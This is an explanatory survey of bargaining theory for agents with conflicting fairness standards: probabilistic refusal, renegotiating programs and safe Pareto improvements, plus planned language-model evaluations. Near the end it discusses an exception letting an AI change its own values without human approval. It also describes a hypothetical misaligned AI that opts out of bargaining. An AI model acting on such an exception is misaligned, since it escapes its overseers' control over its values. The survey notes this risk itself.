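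## Accepting a worse deal without rewarding unfair demands

Agents that share no procedure for resolving a disagreement can still limit their losses from it. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposes that an agent accept less than what it considers its own fair share, but only if the other side also gets less than what the agent considers the other side's fair share. Holding out for more then leaves the other side worse off, whether it is greedy or sincerely has a different idea of fairness, so the agent doesn't need to work out which.

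Yudkowsky's example is a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 2 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets nothing. If both always cooperate, each ends with 12 points, and if both always defect, each ends with 8. The players can read each other's programs and make binding agreements, so they only have to settle which agreement to make.

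Suppose player 2 offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in one if player 1 always cooperates. Player 1 would get 9 points, one more than from constant defection, and player 2 would get 14. But partners who could see that player 1 accepts such offers would never offer it more, so Yudkowsky thinks it should refuse.

Suppose player 2 sincerely believes that (11,13) is fair. If player 1 accepted that, other agents would have a reason to adopt the same belief. Yudkowsky suggests that both could accept (10,11) instead. By player 1's standard, player 2 should have got 12, so it loses a point because of its belief. By player 2's standard, player 1 should have got 11 and has also lost a point. Both still do better than (8,8). The figures are only illustrative, because in this game player 2 can't get more than 12.67 when player 1 gets 11.

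To find such a point, each player works down a list that starts with the outcome it considers fair. Every later entry is worse for both players, and the player who wrote the list gives up more at each step than its partner does, as in (100,100), (98,99), (96,98). If the two lists never meet, the players fall back on mutual defection.

### Refusing at random

Random refusal can create intermediate expected outcomes when no intermediate deal is available. A reader of the 2013 post worked this out for the (11,13) demand. If player 1 accepts it 80 percent of the time and both defect otherwise, player 2 expects 12 points, the same as under (12,12), and player 1 expects 10.4. If player 1 accepts any less often, player 2 would do better asking for (12,12).

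Yudkowsky's *Ultimatum Game* (2016) applies this to the division of $10. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair and the proposer offers $4. If the responder refused every offer below $5, two agents whose ideas of fairness differed by a cent would get nothing. If it accepted every offer, proposers would offer less. It therefore accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer, who would keep $6, then expects just under $5, and the responder expects about $3.33. For any offer *q* below $5, Yudkowsky suggests accepting with probability

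*p* = (5 / (10 − *q*))^1.01

Without the exponent, the proposer would expect exactly $5 from every unfair offer. The exponent makes that expected payoff fall slightly as the offer gets worse. The responder still accepts an offer of $1 about 55 percent of the time.

People refuse more often than this. In the results Yudkowsky cites, responders accepted $4 in 79 percent of cases and $3 in 45 percent, so a proposer could expect $4.74 from the first offer and $3.15 from the second. Refusing this often may be sensible if some other responders accept low offers too readily. Suppose most responders would accept $3 with probability 0.7, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average, but a few would accept it with probability 0.9, which gives $6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is in the second group, proposers do better by offering $3 to everyone than by offering $5. How often an agent needs to refuse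 unfair offers to avoid rewarding them therefore depends on how often proposers expect other agents to accept.

### The rule in the running game

A utilitarian player 1 considers (4,1) fair, and an egalitarian player 2 considers (2,2) fair. Under Yudkowsky's rule, player 1 settles for less than 4 only if player 2 gets less than 1, and player 2 settles for less than 2 only if player 1 gets less than 2. If they attend each of the two concerts together in just under a third of the rounds and go to different concerts in the rest, they can get as close as they like to (2,1). Stastny and colleagues derived the same limit for players with unexploitable policies who each insist on their own favourite.

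Random refusal wastes more than this if the players judge each proposal separately. Player 2 would accept Bach just under half the time, because player 1 gets 4 from it and should get 2. Player 1 would accept Stravinsky just under half the time, because player 2 gets 2 from it and should get 1. If they proposed the two concerts equally often, they would average about (1.5, 0.75), no better than tossing separate coins. To approach (2,1), they have to accept nearly two proposals in three and keep track of the average over the whole series. If player 2 accepted two-thirds of proposals regardless of the mix, player 1 could exploit this by always proposing Bach, and would average 2.67.

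The players lose less when their disagreement is smaller. If player 2 followed the Nash function and considered (3,1.5) fair, the pair could approach (3,1) by matching on Bach in two-thirds of the rounds and on Stravinsky in a sixth. They would fail to match in only a sixth of the rounds instead of a third.

### Giving each player what the other thinks fair

Stuart Armstrong, replying to Yudkowsky, proposed a simpler solution in which each player receives what the other considers fair for it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma example, player 2 thinks player 1 deserves 11 and player 1 thinks player 2 deserves 12, so they get (11,12), one point more each than (10,11). In the running game they get exactly (2,1). Armstrong argues that nothing better is possible if neither player may get more than its partner thinks fair. The formula needs an exception for generous pairs, because with an egalitarian player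 1 and a utilitarian player 2 it would prescribe (4,2), which isn't a possible outcome of the game.

Under this proposal, a player's opinion about fairness affects only its partner's payoff, so a player gains nothing by exaggerating. For example, if player 1 switched from the utilitarian function to the Nash function, it would still get 2, while player 2 would get 1.5 instead of 1.

The main objection is that a player loses nothing by claiming that the other deserves less. Player 1 could claim that player 2 deserves only 0.8 and would still get 2. One reply describes agents called pirates, which choose the outcome that is worse for the other player when two outcomes are equally good for themselves. Another points out that a player could threaten to make a harsher claim unless its partner made concessions. Armstrong agrees that blackmail is possible but thinks every system is open to it. Even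 if a lottery chose one player to decide everything, the players could bargain by promising to be better or worse dictators.

Partners willing to adopt whatever idea of fairness they hear would create a further problem. Even one of them would make it worthwhile for an agent to exaggerate what it considers fair, since exaggerating does the agent no harm with everyone else.

Yudkowsky's version deters this by making a partner lose a little more for each step away from the fair outcome. Suppose each player in the running game lets its partner have 0.1 less for every point by which the player's own payoff falls short of its fair payoff. The players then get about (1.88, 0.79). If player 1 lowered its claim about what player 2 deserves from 1 to 0.8, they would get (1.86, 0.59), so player 1 would now lose slightly by exaggerating. Armstrong's proposal is the special case in which this penalty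 is zero. A larger penalty deters exaggeration more strongly, but it also lowers the payoffs of players who honestly disagree.

### Sets of fair outcomes

*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalizes these ideas for any number of players. A player's fair set contains every outcome in which the player does not consider itself exploited. The procedure keeps only the outcomes in everyone's fair set, then chooses one where no player could do better under another remaining outcome without making someone else worse off.

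If players could choose any fair sets, those sets might not overlap. The definition therefore requires, roughly, that each player has some response that leaves it unexploited whatever the others do, and that its acceptable responses don't change abruptly as the others' behaviour changes. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the fair sets overlap. To find a Pareto-optimal outcome within the overlap, one can maximise player 1's payoff, then player 2's among the outcomes that achieve that maximum, and so on.

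In one example, a Prisoner's Dilemma pays each player 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. Each player thinks it should cooperate 90 percent of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each will accept less than 1.1, but for every point it falls short, it lowers the most it will let the other get by 0.1, starting from 0.8. The best outcome that both accept is for each to cooperate about 77 percent of the time, for payoffs of about 0.77. Armstrong's proposal would have given them 0.8 each, so the penalty accounts for only about 0.03 of the 0.23 that each loses relative to mutual cooperation, and the incompatible demands account for the rest.

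In this definition, "fair" means only that a player isn't exploited. The player may still be willing to exploit others. Suppose player 2 accepts any outcome in which it cooperates, and player 1 objects only to getting less than player 2. The overlap between the outcomes they accept then runs from (1,1) to (2,−1). Every outcome in it is Pareto-optimal, and the procedure picks one arbitrarily.

The running game has the same difficulty if the players meet once and must randomise independently. The outcomes that both accept include (2, 0.67), where each goes to Bach with probability 2/3, and (1.33, 1), where each goes with probability 1/3. Within the overlap, neither outcome can be improved for one player without hurting the other. The players rank the two outcomes differently, so they have a new bargaining problem. If they can instead follow a shared schedule of matches and misses, (2, 1) is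 the best outcome in the overlap for both.

### What an agent has to know

Yudkowsky assumes that each agent already has a way to identify the fair outcome, and calls this assumption "magical". It is more plausible for agents with a welfare function. The rule doesn't require a common unit of payoff, because it compares what a player gets only with what that same player should have got. If we tripled player 1's payoffs but player 2 still considered Stravinsky fair, player 2 would still accept Bach just under half the time.

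But player 2 does need to know player 1's payoffs. If player 1 pretended that Bach was worth only 3 to it, player 2 would accept Bach nearly two-thirds of the time, and player 1's true average payoff would be almost 2.67. The rule removes the reward for exaggerating one's idea of fairness but not for misreporting one's payoffs. According to Yudkowsky, Armstrong had earlier proved that no bargaining solution can always be Pareto-optimal and also give agents no incentive to lie about their utility functions. The rule was a response to that proof, and it gives up some efficiency to keep the incentives stable. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024) advises an agent that knows nothing about a threatener's payoffs to refuse outright.

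An agent also has to know what its partner could get elsewhere. In Yudkowsky's example, a seller tries to penalise a buyer by offering half as many paperclips at a lower, less fair price. This fails if the buyer can get the same offer next door and end up with all the paperclips for less money. Similarly, if player 1 had an alternative worth 1 whenever the players failed to coordinate, it would still get 2.5 on average when player 2 refused Bach half the time. Player 2 would have to accept Bach less than a third of the time to bring player 1's average payoff below 2.

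Repeated offers cause trouble even when both sides know the payoffs. A reader of Samin's post suggests that a responder who has refused one unfair offer should refuse every later unfair one but still accept an equal split. Samin replies that a proposer could then open by asking for $9 of the $10. If the responder accepts half the time and they split equally otherwise, the proposer averages $7. Samin's remedy is to reject the opening offer, explain the policy, and treat the next offer as final. But a partner may improve its offer for an honest reason, such as discovering that its alternative was worse than it thought, and the responder can't easily tell this from a tactic.

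With three or more players, refusing one player's unfair demand may also hurt another who asked for nothing unusual. *Cooperative Oracles* finds a mutually acceptable outcome for any number of players but doesn't prevent this harm. One reader of Yudkowsky's original post suggested giving a third party the value that two disagreeing players would otherwise waste. This would require an outsider who could use the value and whom neither player could secretly bribe, and it wouldn't work when the value can't be transferred, as with a missed concert.

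### Partners that do not respond

The rule discourages unfair demands only if partners anticipate it and adjust. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, sees little reason to expect this. An agent that follows the rule refuses to let its partner's demand determine its policy, because that would make it exploitable. Its partner can reason the same way, ignore the rule, and commit to a high demand in the hope that most agents will give in. DiGiovanni adds that agents may have to bargain long before they are capable enough to converge on one method, and that even agents with the same decision theory may model the situation differently.

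Delays in verifying commitments make this worse. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) describes two AIs that each commit a successor to demanding 60 percent of a resource. If each can verify the other's commitment only after a delay, both may be bound before either learns that their demands conflict, much like Schelling's letters.

Samin would treat a fixed demand like any other. If a stone with a threat written on it demands $6 of the $10, the responder should still accept with a probability just under 5/6, because accepting more often would lead people to send more stones. This is reasonable only when somebody chose the demand. As Yudkowsky notes, it would be silly to refuse the harvest from a field because the yield was unfair. A trained policy that always goes to Stravinsky falls between these two cases. It can't respond to refusals, so refusing it makes sense only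 if its developer, or the developers of later agents, will learn from the result.

A partner might also decline to take part. DiGiovanni imagines a misaligned AI that expects a friendly one to back down to avoid a damaging conflict. A procedure that makes disagreement less damaging would encourage the friendly AI to demand more, so the misaligned one opts out. In the running game, player 1 can get at most 2 under the rule, but it gets 4 whenever player 2 gives in. It should therefore opt out if it thinks player 2 would otherwise give in more than half the time. The friendly AI could promise not to raise its demands, but the other side would have to verify what it would have demanded without the procedure.

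Random refusal also requires partners to trust that the roll is honest. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an employee who told a manager the probability of staying at the company after each possible performance rating, including 90 percent after an average one. The rating was average, so the employee rolled a ten-sided die in private, and stayed. The employee had offered a way to make the roll verifiable, but the company didn't think it necessary. Agents with more at stake and less trust would probably insist on a verifiable roll.

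### Cheaper disagreement

The rule makes honest disagreement less harmful but does little to reduce it. In the running example, a utilitarian and an egalitarian who apply the rule perfectly still fail to coordinate in at least a third of their rounds, however long they play. Neither has a selfish reason to change its mind, since a more moderate view would mainly benefit its partner.

Agents could treat frequent refusals as evidence that their idea of fairness is unusual. One of Samin's readers objects that this updating could make an agent exploitable again, and that without it the losses could be large in complicated real negotiations. Samin would allow it for children learning how much effort different tasks take, but probably not for an adult bargaining with strangers, and never in favour of an asymmetric split. Armstrong instead suggests that the players negotiate from the wasteful outcome,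 with each offering to moderate its view if the other does. Taking turns, which gives payoffs of (3,1.5), would be better for both than (2,1), but so would several other agreements on how often to choose Bach. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* studies such renegotiation between programs that can read each other's code.

Refusing unfair demands only some of the time can still be too dangerous when failure is a disaster. Samin applies random refusal to a game of Chicken in which each driver loses 100 points in a crash, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and the fair payoff is 2. Against an opponent committed to going straight, the recommended policy is to swerve 97 percent of the time. The opponent then expects 1.85, which is less than the fair payoff, so it has no reason to make the commitment.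 But the policy also means deliberately crashing in 3 percent of such encounters, and a developer whose agent negotiates over something like war might reasonably prefer an agent that sometimes gets exploited.

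## Limiting the damage without agreeing on what is fair

Under random refusal, some negotiations still fail and do their full damage. Another approach makes failure less harmful without changing the agents' demands. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. It is called safe because nobody has to predict how the bargaining would have gone.

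### Two countries and a desert

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduce the idea with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each parliament sends a representative, who either demands the desert or lets the other country have it. By default both bring an army, and the payoffs are:

| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
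|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −5, −5 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The parliaments trust their representatives' judgment but cannot tell whether the two countries will end up at war. If both came without armies, the payoffs when both make demands would be (1,1) instead of (−5,−5), and the other payoffs would stay the same. But neither country will disarm alone, because an unarmed country facing an armed one gets −5, while the armed one gets 5.

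The safe Pareto improvement is a pair of public, binding instructions. Each parliament tells its representative to come without an army but to act as if the payoff would still be −5 if both sides make demands, perhaps by tying the representative's pay to that figure. Each instruction applies only if the other country gives the same one. The representatives then face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands. If they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −5. Otherwise the payoffs stay the same.

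This argument assumes that representatives never choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is debatable, since people in Roth's lottery-ticket experiments bargained differently over prizes in chips than over prizes in money. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest treating such context as information separate from the game. The assumption would then either not apply or require translating the context along with the players' options. They assume in their analysis that no such context matters.

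Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a version in which the representatives play as usual, but a better outcome replaces any clash. This version suits the running game, where agents could respond to a mismatch by drawing a shared lottery with equal chances of both going to Bach, both going to Stravinsky, and failing to meet. The lottery's average payoffs are (2, 1). Agents that randomise independently mismatch five times in nine, so adding the lottery would raise their average payoffs from (1.33, 0.67) to (2.44, 1.22).

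This works only if the agents still choose as if a mismatch paid nothing. If they took the lottery into account, they would be playing a different game:

| | Player 2 picks B | Player 2 picks S |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks B** | 4, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **Player 1 picks S** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

When player 1 insists on Bach, player 2 now gets 1 whether it gives in or not. Player 2 therefore loses nothing by insisting, and neither does player 1. If both always insisted, they would average (2,1). If player 2 used to give in, player 1 would then get two points less a round than before.

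### Programs that renegotiate

The two parliaments set up their arrangement jointly. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, ask whether players would choose something similar separately, each maximising its own expected payoff. Each player submits a program that can read the other's code before it acts. A renegotiation program works as follows:

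1. Check whether the partner's program also renegotiates. If it doesn't, follow the default program, which is whatever the player would otherwise have submitted.
2. Work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. If this outcome is wasteful, compare the better outcomes that the two programs propose instead.
4. If the proposals are the same, carry out the proposed outcome. Otherwise, carry out the default one.

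Two countries that would otherwise go to war over territory could instead hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory is what its chance of winning the war would have been.

The last step brings back the original problem, because the players can also disagree about the replacement. After a mismatch in the running game, player 1 might propose (3,1.5) and player 2 might propose (2.5,1.75), which would leave each with 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program announce a set of acceptable replacements, which can depend on the partner's program. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap that can't be improved for one player without hurting the other.

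### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantee is based on each player's lowest payoff in any efficient (Pareto-optimal) outcome. In the running game, this is 2 for player 1, when both go to Stravinsky, and 1 for player 2, when both go to Bach. These payoffs, (2,1), are called the Pareto meet minimum. They are what each player would get by giving in completely, and Armstrong's proposal gives these players the same payoffs.

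The theorem assumes that each player submits the program that is best given its beliefs about its partner, though those beliefs may be wrong. If the resulting programs would leave some player with less than its guaranteed payoff, each player can add certain outcomes to its acceptable set without expecting to lose by it. If both do so, both get at least their guaranteed payoffs.

After a mismatch in the running game, player 1 would add to its acceptable outcomes every outcome that gives player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 at least 2, from (2,1) to (4,1). Player 2 would add every outcome that gives player 1 exactly 2 and player 2 at least 1, from (2,1) to (2,2). The two additions overlap only at (2,1). If the players had no other acceptable outcomes in common, they would get (2,1) instead of (0,0), without having agreed on it beforehand.

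DiGiovanni and colleagues need two conditions on what the players believe:

- A partner that never renegotiates responds to a renegotiation program as it would to that program's default.
- A partner does not respond to the added outcomes by withdrawing others that it would have accepted.

The second condition is plausible because the options player 1 adds give player 2 no more than it could get by giving in. If player 1 also added (3,1.5), player 2 would have a reason to stop accepting (4,1) and hold out for more. The theorem also requires that the rule for picking from the overlap never makes a player worse off when the new options are at least as good for both players as the old choice.

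The theorem shows only that players don't expect to lose by adding these outcomes. Concluding that they will add them also requires assuming that they prefer the program with more chances of agreement when the expected payoffs are equal.

### Why the guarantee cannot be higher

Two players can meet all these conditions and still end up barely above (2, 1). Suppose player 1 expects player 2 to accept any outcome that gives player 1 at most 3.9. The best such outcome for player 1 is (3.9, 1.05), so it accepts nothing that gives player 2 more than 1.05. If player 2 expects player 1 to accept any outcome that gives player 2 at most 1.95, it aims for (2.1, 1.95) and accepts nothing that gives player 1 more than 2.1. They can then get at most (2.1, 1.05), although (3, 1.5) would be better for both.

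DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that this can happen in any bargaining problem of this kind, with final payoffs as close to the guarantee as we like. Further rounds of renegotiation don't raise the guarantee, even if every round must make both players better off, because each player can offer tiny improvements while it waits for a large concession.

### How this differs from a compromise

A norm-switching agent resolves a clash by adopting a principle its partner accepts. With renegotiation, a utilitarian agent can keep demanding Bach and an egalitarian one Stravinsky. They only have to agree that (2,1) is better than (0,0), which is true under all four standard welfare functions. They can still negotiate for more than (2,1), but the theorem doesn't cover how they should divide the extra gains.

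However, (2,1) is a poor result by either agent's standard, because its total is 3 when 5 was possible and its smaller payoff is 1 when 2 was possible. The guarantee is more valuable when failure is worse. If both players lost 100 points in any mismatch, they would still be guaranteed (2,1).

In some games the guarantee is worth nothing. In Schelling's house sale, a man who concedes everything does no better than if he had lost the sale. In the desert game, invading an unarmed country gives the invader 5 and the victim −5. This outcome is efficient because no other outcome gives the invader as much, so each country's lowest efficient payoff is −5, the same as in a war. Oesterheld and Conitzer's instructions do much better in that game because they replace the war with (1,1).

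### Who would agree to take part

A safe Pareto improvement makes everyone better off if everyone bargains as they would have without it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda is about whether agents would bargain that way, and whether each would want to take part. An agent may fear that its partner will bargain harder once failure does less damage, whether or not that partner takes part. Agents may also insist on different safe Pareto improvements.

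The agenda considers two promises that an agent could make to reassure its partner:

- **Participation independence:** its demands are the same as if the partner had not taken part.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** its demands are the same as if it had known in advance that the partner would not take part.

Suppose player 2 expects player 1 to take part and therefore commits to Stravinsky, whatever player 1 then does. This satisfies the first promise, but it violates the second if player 2 would have chosen Bach had it known that player 1 would stay out. If player 1 does stay out, it gets 0 instead of 4 because player 2 wrongly expected a cushion. The Center has not settled whether agents need to make the second promise. That promise would be harder to keep, because developers would have to make sure that they had not already made an agent's demands tougher in expectation of a cushion.

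The agenda also acknowledges a flaw in the published renegotiation method. The method offers the fallback to any partner that uses the same kind of program, including one that bargains harder because of the offer. In the running game, player 2 could refuse Bach and still be sure of getting 1. The likely fix is to offer the fallback only to partners that don't bargain harder because of it. The Center expects this to be straightforward but has not yet formally confirmed that it works. Until it does, the condition that partners won't withdraw outcomes they would have accepted is the weakest part of the argument.

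The method also requires enough transparency for each agent to verify what its partner will do and what it would have done in other circumstances. That is realistic for short programs, but much harder for a neural network whose bargaining policy even its developer can't read. The theorem also assumes that both players commit at the same time. The Center's unpublished work suggests that the main argument holds without this assumption, but the Center still has to check the details.

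### Promises that others can check afterwards

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for safe Pareto improvements that need less transparency. They study promises that an observer can check by watching what the players do, the simplest being a promise not to use a certain option. In one example, a contract lawyer publicly gives up hidden loopholes, so the other party no longer has to insist on a simple, inflexible contract. If both make low demands, their payoffs rise from (3,3) to (4,4).

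Another method is a token game. The players promise to bring about a particular real outcome for each combination of moves, then choose moves that have no effect in themselves. Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate this with two countries that dispute part of a newly ice-free seaway. Each can claim it by sending its navy or by making an announcement.

| Claims | Default payoffs | Token-game payoffs |
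|---|---|---|
| Both by announcement | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| First by navy, second by announcement | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both by navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Every token payoff is 0.6 times the default payoff plus 2, so each country has the same reasons for choosing each move as before. The extra value comes from outcomes in which both countries claim the whole seaway, which neither would risk by default. For example, a lottery between (8,−1) and (−1,8) produces the expected payoffs (5,2). Two naval claims still lead to a real war half the time, because a milder result would give the countries more reason to send their navies. Observers need to see only the token moves, the lottery draws and the final actions, so the countries' own leaders can play without revealing how they decide.

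The running game doesn't allow such a token game. Both matches are efficient, so the token game would have to leave them at (4,1) and (2,2). The only rescaling of player 1's payoffs that keeps 4 at 4 and 2 at 2 also keeps 0 at 0, and the same reasoning applies to player 2. A mismatch would therefore still give (0,0). Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, prove that promises to destroy some of one's own payoff can't remove this obstacle when a two-player game has two different efficient outcomes of this kind.

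Transferring points between the players can help, but only player 1 benefits. Under the 2026 paper's method, the best token game would have payoffs of (4,1) for a match on Bach, (3,2) for a match on Stravinsky and (2,0) for a mismatch. The players could produce (3,2) by both going to Bach and player 1 giving player 2 one point. Player 2 never loses or gains from this arrangement, so its developer might reasonably refuse to sign.

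A more unusual proposal brings in an outside investor. The players promise that they will actually always go to Bach together, and use payments to give each player what it would have received from the token moves. The investor gets the surplus, which is one point when the token moves match on Stravinsky and five when they don't match. If the investor expects the players to randomise independently, the right to this surplus is worth 3 points. Selling it at that price and splitting the proceeds equally raises the players' average payoffs from (1.33, 0.67) to (2.83, 2.17), which add up to the maximum total of 5. The sale price must stay hidden until the players have moved, so that it doesn't influence their choices. The players must also be able to transfer payoffs to each other and to the investor.

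Sauerberg and Oesterheld compared these methods on random games with three to nine actions per player, using 50,000 games of each size. Token games with payments produced safe Pareto improvements substantially more often than earlier methods did, and the improvements were larger. But payments tended to make it harder to choose between the available improvements, because the players could redistribute the gains in many ways.

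If the players can credibly reveal what they would have done by default, they can promise to replace any wasteful outcome with a less wasteful one. This would work in the running game, but it again requires evidence about how an agent decides. An agent that expects the replacement also has a reason to claim a tougher default than its real one.

### Keeping the option open

The Center expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that earlier decisions could prevent this. One kind of safe Pareto improvement is a surrogate goal, a new goal that an agent gives its successor so that others will threaten the new goal instead of something that really matters. The Center's 2026 agenda gives the example of a developer that forbids its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war had killed everyone who could give approval, the AI would be unable to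 adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult any humans. That exception seems risky, since it gives an AI a reason to argue that its preferred change of values qualifies.

The agenda also includes planned tests of language models. Some would check whether a model endorses irreversible commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements, or fails to suggest a safe Pareto improvement where one would clearly help. Others would check whether models understand the concept and know which questions about it remain open. The Center wants to begin with simple conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to others, including games of *Welfare Diplomacy*. It warns that training based on such tests could backfire, for instance by making models delay useful commitments.

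Few results are available so far, and there seem to be no published failure rates for particular models. The agenda reports that current models are "mostly poor" at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with substantial context, but describes this evidence as anecdotal. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning*, describes a workflow for the tests and discusses which failures are unambiguously bad. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions initial evaluations of models' willingness to make unwise commitments and a benchmark still under construction, and says that limited staff capacity is holding the work back. The Center is also unsure how well results from current models would apply to later ones.
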